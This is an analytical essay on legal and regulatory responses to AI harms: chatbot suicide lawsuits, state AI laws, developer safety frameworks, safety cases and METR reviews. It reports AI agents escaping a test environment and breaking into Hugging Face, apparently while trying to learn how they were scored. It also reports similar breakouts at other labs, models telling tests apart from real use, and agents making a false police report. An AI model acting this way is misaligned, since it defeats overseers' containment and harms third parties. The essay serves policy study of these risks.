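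Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to causation, and a jury should hear about them. OpenAI's argument from its terms of service is weaker, because the company knew that teenagers used ChatGPT without asking their parents. It also ran a system to detect messages about self-harm, which is hard to explain unless it foresaw that people would send them. The hundred referrals help OpenAI, but they also show that ChatGPT repeatedly detected a crisis and then continued the conversation.

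### The coordinated California cases

Seven more people or families sued OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025. Four of the suits concern deaths by suicide, and in the other three the plaintiffs describe delusions or breakdowns they survived. The suits concern six adults and one teenager, and the plaintiffs say some of these users had no earlier mental health problems (Fortune, 2025). Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the suits, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to release GPT-4o before a rival model from Google. It also alleges that the company already had the technical means to interrupt dangerous conversations and chose not to use them.

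On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that 12 cases be coordinated as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), so that one judge would handle the evidence and legal arguments they have in common. OpenAI supported the plan, but Matthew Raine and the bank that brought another of the suits opposed it. The order put every case on hold, including the Raines' case, which was the oldest, until a coordinating judge took over.

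That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August. By 1 December he had 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The newspaper described the choice between "product" and "service" as a central open question. Organising the litigation took up much of the first year, and the families had no ruling on whether OpenAI could be strictly liable.

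Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Seeborg found that the state cases would not resolve all of the federal suit's claims.

### Criminal statutes in a civil suit

Four of the families who sued OpenAI in November 2025 accused it of assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter. Both are crimes, but no prosecutor is involved and nobody at OpenAI could go to prison because of these lawsuits. The families use the criminal statutes to support a claim for damages.

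California makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to commit suicide. Its involuntary manslaughter law covers some deaths that result from acting without due caution. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the plaintiff proves that:

1. the defendant broke a statute;
2. the violation caused the death or injury;
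3. the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm;
4. the person harmed belonged to the group the statute protects.

For example, a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child has probably broken a law meant to protect that child, so the parents don't need an expert to explain what a careful driver would have done. A family suing OpenAI also only has to prove the violation on the balance of probabilities, not beyond reasonable doubt.

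The assisted-suicide statute is hard to use against a chatbot company because of the word "deliberately". The appeal court in the Osbourne case held that it requires intentional participation in a particular person's suicide, and the singer had never heard of the boy who died. OpenAI's program did respond to a particular person, but no employee knew of the user. The manslaughter statute probably fits better because it does not require intent to kill, though it does require severe carelessness.

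### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has described ChatGPT as an accomplice, then as a falsely advertised product, and most recently as a technology its makers cannot control.

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. On 9 April 2026, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier announced an investigation of OpenAI, saying in a post that its activities had "facilitated" the shooting (Fabbro 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). He later extended the inquiry to possible criminal charges (Rohrer 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). Florida can punish someone who helps or encourages a crime as severely as the person who commits it. But to convict OpenAI, prosecutors would have to show that the company meant to help the gunman, or that such an intention can be attributed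 to it. In a separate suit by a victim's widow, OpenAI maintains that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

On 1 June, while the criminal inquiry was still open, Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. It begins by disputing OpenAI's web page about parental controls.

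Florida's consumer-protection claim avoids the hardest problem in the families' cases, which is proving that ChatGPT caused a death. The state only has to show that OpenAI's assurances about safety were likely to mislead reasonable customers. The drawbacks are that penalties for deception go to the state and that a company can sometimes end the deception by changing its advertising.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but in September a federal judge sent it back, ruling that it belonged in state court even though one claim relied on a federal children's privacy law (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

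On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) explains that he wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT. He also wants limits on ChatGPT's use of first-person language and on techniques that prolong conversations. His motion cites incidents unrelated to suicide, including the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It also cites the company's own calls for regulation: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

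Both main requests have weaknesses. A ban on minors would work only as well as OpenAI can identify them. If one county court halted new models, it would affect people everywhere and could leave users with older models that handle conversations about suicide worse. Independent checks before a release would avoid that problem.

The court had not ruled on the motion by mid-November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). Other states have relied on consumer-protection law. On 14 October, eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the complaints share long passages and resemble the states' earlier cases against Meta over children's use of social media, which ended in a settlement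 in August.

### Parental controls, age prediction and retrained replies

The companies have also made engineering changes, mostly after the first lawsuits. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in any week about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that was over a million people.

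OpenAI said it had retrained its model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. On a test of over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91 percent of the new version's replies met the company's standard, up from 77 percent for the previous version. This is a real improvement if the test is sound, but OpenAI wrote both the test and the standard. Clinicians who judged the model's replies on mental health agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

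In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and most of the users in the lawsuits had used ChatGPT that way. It later reported more than 95 percent reliability in long conversations with its new model.

Independent tests have given a more mixed picture:

- Researchers led by RAND, a policy institute, put 30 questions about suicide to three leading chatbots 100 times each and published the results in August 2025. The chatbots generally answered the safest questions and refused the most dangerous ones, but their replies to the questions in between were inconsistent.
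- The Center for Countering Digital Hate sent 120 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders to two OpenAI models. In October 2025 it reported harmful answers from the newer GPT-5 to 53 percent of them, and from GPT-4o to 43 percent. These tests took place before OpenAI announced the retrained version.
- Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and Stanford researchers concluded in November 2025 that the leading chatbots were unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. The programs did better in short exchanges and missed warning signs in longer ones.
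- Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, reported in February 2026 that crisis messages in ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical service, appeared unpredictably. In some cases they were less likely to appear when the imagined patient had a more definite plan.

Only the last of these tests came after the retraining, and it covered a specialised service, so it is unclear how much safer ordinary ChatGPT conversations became.

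OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours, turn off features and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. A Washington Post columnist got around the controls in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. The controls also depend on parents suspecting a problem. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Charbel Habib describes the chatbot's influence on his 15-year-old son Mathias, who died in Lebanon in April 2026, but the family had not worried about ChatGPT while Mathias was using it.

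OpenAI's age prediction system, which the company began to use widely in January 2026, works without a parent's help. It estimates whether someone is under 18 from signals such as the times they use the account, and gives likely minors a more restricted version of the chatbot. Adults wrongly classed as minors can prove their age. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that the system had at one point classed about 12 percent of minors as adults. OpenAI could reduce that error by treating more people as minors, but it would then have to ask more adults for a selfie or an identity document.

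Character.AI went furthest by ending open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. The ban removes the risk for every child the company identifies, but it also cuts off lonely teenagers who found the characters comforting. Neither the ban nor parental controls can protect adults, who make up most of the people in the November 2025 lawsuits against OpenAI.

### Three state laws

| | California, SB 243 | New York, AI companion law | Illinois, therapy law |
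|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 | August 2025 |
| Who must comply | Operators of chatbots that can meet a user's social needs | Operators of AI companions that simulate a continuing relationship | Anyone offering therapy, including through AI |
| Main duties | Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and refer users in crisis to help. Remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Have a protocol for detecting suicidal expressions and refer users to help. Remind users that the companion isn't human | Leave therapy to licensed professionals, who may use AI for administrative and some supporting tasks |
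| Who can enforce it | An injured person, by suing | The attorney general | The state's licensing department |
| Money | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 a day | Up to $10,000 per violation |

California's private right of action is the most useful of these provisions for families. The $1,000 minimum in damages is small, but families can compare a company's published protocol with the chat record. They could also argue that breaking the new law is negligence per se, as other families have argued about the criminal statutes. The same law requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued, which should produce the first regular public data on these referrals. Another California law, AB 316, bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

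New York's law is narrower than California's and might not have changed much in Adam Raine's case. It requires a referral to crisis services when the system detects suicidal expressions, and by OpenAI's count ChatGPT gave him more than 100 such referrals. A company could meet that duty while its chatbot continued to harm the user in the same conversation. California's requirement is better because a company's protocol must also deal with what the chatbot writes.

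Illinois treats the problem as one of professional licensing. Its law can stop a company from marketing a "robot therapist", but someone who confides in a general chatbot has not sought therapy, and the company has not offered it. The California Supreme Court drew the same distinction for people in 1988, when it held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no legal duty to prevent a parishioner's suicide.

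The Illinois law may also discourage careful services more than careless ones. In 2025, Dartmouth researchers published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, in which staff watched for signs of danger. Symptoms among participants with depression fell by an average of 51 percent, much more than in the comparison group. Patients in Illinois could not use such a tool as an independent therapist, but they could still talk to a general chatbot that is not marketed as therapy. Defenders of the law can reply that one supervised trial of 210 people is too little evidence for unsupervised use, and that licensing gives patients someone to file a complaint against.

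### What the evidence on causation can support

A few dozen lawsuits cannot show that chatbots have raised the number of suicides. In their petition, the California lawyers cited 67.7 million weekly ChatGPT users in the United States in August 2025. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 9,500 of ChatGPT's users would die by suicide each year even if the program had no effect. Many of those people would have mentioned their distress to ChatGPT.

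A serious effect would also be invisible in national figures. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide risk by 5 percent, about 475 more people would die each year. That is roughly 1 percent of American suicides, and the national total often changes by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

Studies of chatbot users have found both harm and benefit, but the three described here did not measure deaths. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, about 30 said that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so some of those students might have recovered anyway. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the program, but participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may use it more. Danish psychiatrists searched the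 records of nearly 54,000 patients and in 2026 reported 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. The true number is probably higher, because staff rarely ask about chatbots.

OpenAI could produce better evidence than outsiders can. When it introduces a safeguard gradually, it can compare the conversations of users who have it with those of users who don't. Linking chat records to hospital or death records would reveal more, but would require access to some of people's most private messages.

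A jury must instead decide whether one program was a substantial factor in one death. It may have the entire conversation, a far more detailed record than most suicides leave. Jurors can then see what the chatbot wrote and how the person's messages changed afterwards, but not what the person chose to leave out or what would have happened if they had closed the app.

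## Is catastrophic AI risk an engineering, security or liability problem?

A jury in a chatbot case assesses the harm after someone has died. This approach suits catastrophic risk badly, because no lawsuit could make up for a disaster that killed thousands of people, and the company responsible would probably go bankrupt before paying for much of the damage. The usual worries are that AI could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a crippling cyberattack, or escape the control of the people running it. The examples of catastrophe in California's law are endangering 50 lives or causing $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

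AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so the debate is about forecasts and whose should count. Developers mostly rely on their own tests, while security officials rely on assessments they often keep secret. Supporters of liability would let developers make the forecast but have them pay for harm caused by their carelessness.

### Developers' own safety frameworks

The companies were first to write down how they would manage these risks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents within eight months. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most frameworks work roughly like this:

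1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold at which that capability would need extra safeguards.
3. It tests each new model against the threshold. Tests of this kind are called model evaluations.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, or the company can't rule that out, it adds safeguards before release.
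5. The company decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

This has worked as its designers hoped at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because its tests could not rule out that the model would help a novice make such a weapon. The company did this without waiting for a regulator to prove anything or for someone to be hurt.

The weakness is that the same company writes the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and earns money from the release, and it can also change the rules. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if its safety measures fell behind, Time magazine reported. Both companies had an argument, since a developer that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead.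 But a safety promise that depends on competitors keeping theirs gives the public little protection in a race.

Even an honestly run test can support only a limited conclusion. Suppose a company runs 1,000 trials and never sees its model commit sabotage. The highest sabotage rate *p* consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies (1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, which makes *p* about 0.3 percent. If the model takes a million actions a day inside the company, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 3,000 acts of sabotage a day. The calculation also assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as at work. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

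### What a safety case has to show

Test results need an argument that connects them to a conclusion about safety. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil and gas platform in the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case, and a government regulator has to accept it before the platform can run.

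*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. The first is that the model could not cause one even if it tried (*inability*). The second is that the model might be able to, but monitoring and limited access would stop it (*control*). The third is that the model would not try (*trustworthiness*). The fourth relies on the judgement of AI advisers that people already have good reason to trust.

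The argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe is the easiest to support with tests, but it weakens every time the developer makes a better model. The control argument depends on monitoring that the model cannot defeat. The argument that the model is trustworthy is the hardest to support, because a model that meant harm could give the same test answers as one that didn't.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had been little more than paperwork, partly because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. Developers that write a safety case for a model they have already decided to sell are similarly tempted to assume it is safe, and they don't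 need a regulator to accept the safety case.

### What METR could and could not confirm

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has checked more of these arguments than most outsiders. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) describes the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report.

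Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of another risk, misalignment, from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined that rating.

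| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Was the risk low in July 2026? | Probably |
| Why? | Mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training |
| Did the report rule out misalignment? | No. It was "far from adequate" for doing so confidently |
| Would METR's methods have detected a higher risk? | METR was not confident that they would |
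| Was Anthropic's monitoring as good as the public evidence suggested? | Probably weaker, judging by examples withheld from the public version |

In the terms above, METR accepted the inability argument and was much less convinced by the other two. The reassurance therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and may not hold for later ones.

The last row is the best evidence for giving outsiders access to withheld material. Someone who read only the public report would have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring than METR did after seeing the withheld examples. The public still can't check METR's judgment, because the examples remain secret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, offers a partial remedy. It states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions.

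Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a critic access and letting it publish an unflattering verdict. But this access is voluntary, and a company that expected a bad review could choose not to ask for one.

### California moves from liability to disclosure

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have turned several engineering and security practices into legal duties. State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the attorney general could have sought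 a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone would use the system in a high-risk setting. Critics also feared that developers would stop releasing open models because they could not control what other people did with them.

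Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener used their "trust but verify" approach when he expanded another bill, SB 53, in July 2025 (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*), and Newsom signed it that September. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policy. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, is more critical, reporting that the state traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

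In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
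| Who must comply | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Suppliers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and hire an outside auditor every year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Document the model. For the most capable, also test it and reduce its risks |
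| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, $3 million for a repeat | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
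| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

Under SB 1047, a court would have had to decide whether a developer had been careful enough, but under SB 53 it would mostly decide whether the developer did what it said it would do. A company can therefore comply with SB 53 by faithfully following a weak framework.

In February 2026 a watchdog group made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The dispute was over what OpenAI had meant by the framework's wording, which the company can make clearer or looser in the next edition. The maximum fine is $1 million, only 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full set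 of duties.

SB 53 gives officials information they did not have before. The law firm O'Melveny notes that large developers must regularly report to California's Office of Emergency Services on catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which the public would otherwise never hear about. Employees could also provide information, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed the group the law protects. It now mainly covers staff whose job is to manage such risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may not be protected.

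Disclosure laws are vulnerable to constitutional challenge in the United States, because the First Amendment can protect companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. xAI has used that argument against a separate California law on disclosing training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that much depends on how strict a test the appeal judges apply.

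The EU's law goes further than either state's. Since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), the European Commission has been able to test a developer's claims by evaluating a general-purpose model itself, without an invitation, and to restrict the model's sale. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million.

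### Security institutes and early access to models

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, and both renamed them in 2025. In February the British institute became the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team working with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he told the centre to assess foreign AI systems as well as American ones.

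The new names changed little for catastrophic risk, since both bodies already studied weapons and cyberattacks. People who complained of unfair treatment lost out, because a biased hiring program is not a national security threat. Neither body can compel a developer to hand over a model, so both depend on cooperation much as METR does, though they can also draw on secret intelligence.

The US government acted more forcefully in 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.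 OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Export controls let officials require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad, and giving a foreigner access to it inside the United States can also count as an export. These controls suit goods such as machine tools, which a company has to ship. AI companies offer their models worldwide through websites and often don't know their customers' nationalities, so a control on foreign access can easily restrict everyone's access.

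Critics who call this a licensing system point out that the government took two products off the market for 19 days, and that a developer that had just seen this happen to a competitor was hardly free to refuse a request. If a company has to satisfy officials before it can safely launch a model, it effectively needs their permission.

The case against the term is that Congress has passed no law requiring a licence. A developer that declines to share a model early breaks no rule, and many models reach the public without government review. Export controls also long predate AI and usually target foreign access.

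This arrangement would be better described as an informal veto than as licensing, because it lacks features of licensing such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision, reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. A maker of airliners, by contrast, knows which tests a new plane must pass. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so developers and the public can't tell what standard officials apply, or whether they treat one company more harshly than another.

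The security frame's main advantage is speed, since the Commerce Department did not first have to prove that anyone had been harmed. Its main gap is that a review in the last 30 days before release comes too late to catch what a model does during training and testing.

### Responses to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

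OpenAI treated the break-in mainly as a failure of containment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mostly to learn how the test was scored, which is close to what Deborah Stone calls a mechanical story. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks (Axios, August 2026). It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

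OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the new rules. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. These measures address what went wrong in July, and no court could have ordered them so quickly. However, OpenAI still decides whether its own safety cases are convincing.

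*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the break-in fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, and notes that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The vetoed SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because it covered failures of control that made a catastrophe more likely even if nobody was hurt. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 paid too little attention to where companies used their models, yet the models that broke into Hugging Face were still experimental.

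In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI, both supported by OpenAI. Xinhua reports that one sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors by 2029. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was building its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. On 18 September, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the governor had revived parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024 through an order that his successor could cancel after taking office in January 2027.

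California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, citing two much older laws on the front page of his complaint. The first is the state's unfair competition law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI promised strict control of its experiments while using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The second is public nuisance law, which prohibits activities that endanger or obstruct the community at large and lets a court order the offender to remove the danger.

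The complaint also disputes what caused the attack. Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack entirely foreseeable, which shifts attention from the agents to the managers who chose the test conditions. He alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. His office had served the company with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)), and he says the company produced little beyond public material and redacted messages.

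The maximum penalty depends on how the court counts violations, because the unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each one. Counting 80 incidents would put the maximum at $200,000, while counting a million misled customers would put it at $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

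Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeal court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes, and they later paid $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court ruled that the state's nuisance law did not cover the marketing of lawful opioid drugs. Bonta has one advantage over the lawyers in those cases, because he is complaining about the company's own experiments and doesn't have to blame it for what customers did with a product.

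OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. Constantin's report that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days partly supports this. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four non-profit groups filed on 12 November, names five developers. Its list of incidents includes unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a halt to further development, as Florida does in its case against OpenAI. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet that test by spending resources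 to fight the disputed practice, so the groups may be able to proceed.

The other authorities are at earlier stages. A coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order that governs the company's conduct for 20 years.

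The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. But the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers argue that it does not cover the July tests (The Next Web, October 2026). The Commission could answer that the exemption covers only work that stays in the laboratory, and that these agents got out.

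| Response | Who must answer | For what | What could follow | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses and new rules | Its own engineers and reviewers | Weak containment and monitoring | Isolated training, faster shutdown, more reviews | In place |
| California's suit | OpenAI | Endangering and misleading the public | Court-ordered changes, penalties, loss of profits | Filed 16 November |
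| Non-profits' suit | Five developers | Unfair business practices | A halt to further development | Filed 12 November |
| FTC inquiry | Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly others | Possible deception or unfairness to consumers | A long-lasting order on conduct | Subpoenas and demands for testimony |
| European Commission | Anthropic and OpenAI | Possible breaches of the AI Act | Fines, limits on sale | Formal investigations planned |

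None of these responses uses criminal law, although a person who broke into Hugging Face in the same way could go to prison. The main US hacking statute punishes intentional access, and OpenAI's staff did not intend the break-in. These responses are also not designed to compensate Hugging Face. The company could bring its own civil claim, which would be a more familiar kind of case than the state's because it involves one victim, a known intruder and a repair bill.

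### The case for societal resilience

All of these remedies try to make developers more careful. But Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the most neglected defence is societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake the world and people who want to leave institutions as they are.

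The three researchers call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, a model may soon be excellent at finding software flaws, where a program can check each attempt, but remain much worse at running a long campaign against an adapting opponent. That would leave time to strengthen defences, though the least time in areas such as hacking, where success is easy to check.

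Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a model asked to write a persuasive email often cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference lies in what the sender plans to do next. Spam filters, browsers and banks have more of the context. Defences outside the model exist for other dangers too. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and sequences, whichever model helped design the sequences. Hospitals and power companies can repair old software and practise working without it. Governments can test sewage for new viruses, which would also help against natural epidemics.

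These measures work no matter who built the model. SB 53 and the export controls do little about a criminal who downloads a capable open model from another country. The Hugging Face case also supports the argument, because OpenAI learned of the break-in from the victim, when its own monitoring should have caught its agents first.

There are two serious objections to resilience. The first concerns who pays. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) insists that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. A small hospital that spends more on security because of a developer's carelessness is subsidising the developer. The second is that resilience spreads responsibility so widely that it can be hard to say who failed.

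The second objection is that a society can't recover from some harms. It can absorb a wave of fraud, but a pandemic may kill millions before a vaccine is ready, and losing control of a very capable system might be permanent. The California complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of this "in the very near term". Anyone who shares their view will think better spam filters and patched hospital software don't address the main danger. Kapoor and his co-authors disagree with them mostly about how soon AI will be able to do open-ended work without human help, and the evidence on that changes with every new model.

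Resilience and duties on developers are compatible. To meet the objection about cost, governments could charge frontier developers a levy and spend it on public defences, much as American oil companies pay a tax on each barrel into a fund for cleaning up spills. Governments could collect the levy without proving that a particular model had caused a particular harm, which is the hardest step in most of the lawsuits.

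## Does the frame choose the remedy, or does the law at hand choose the frame?

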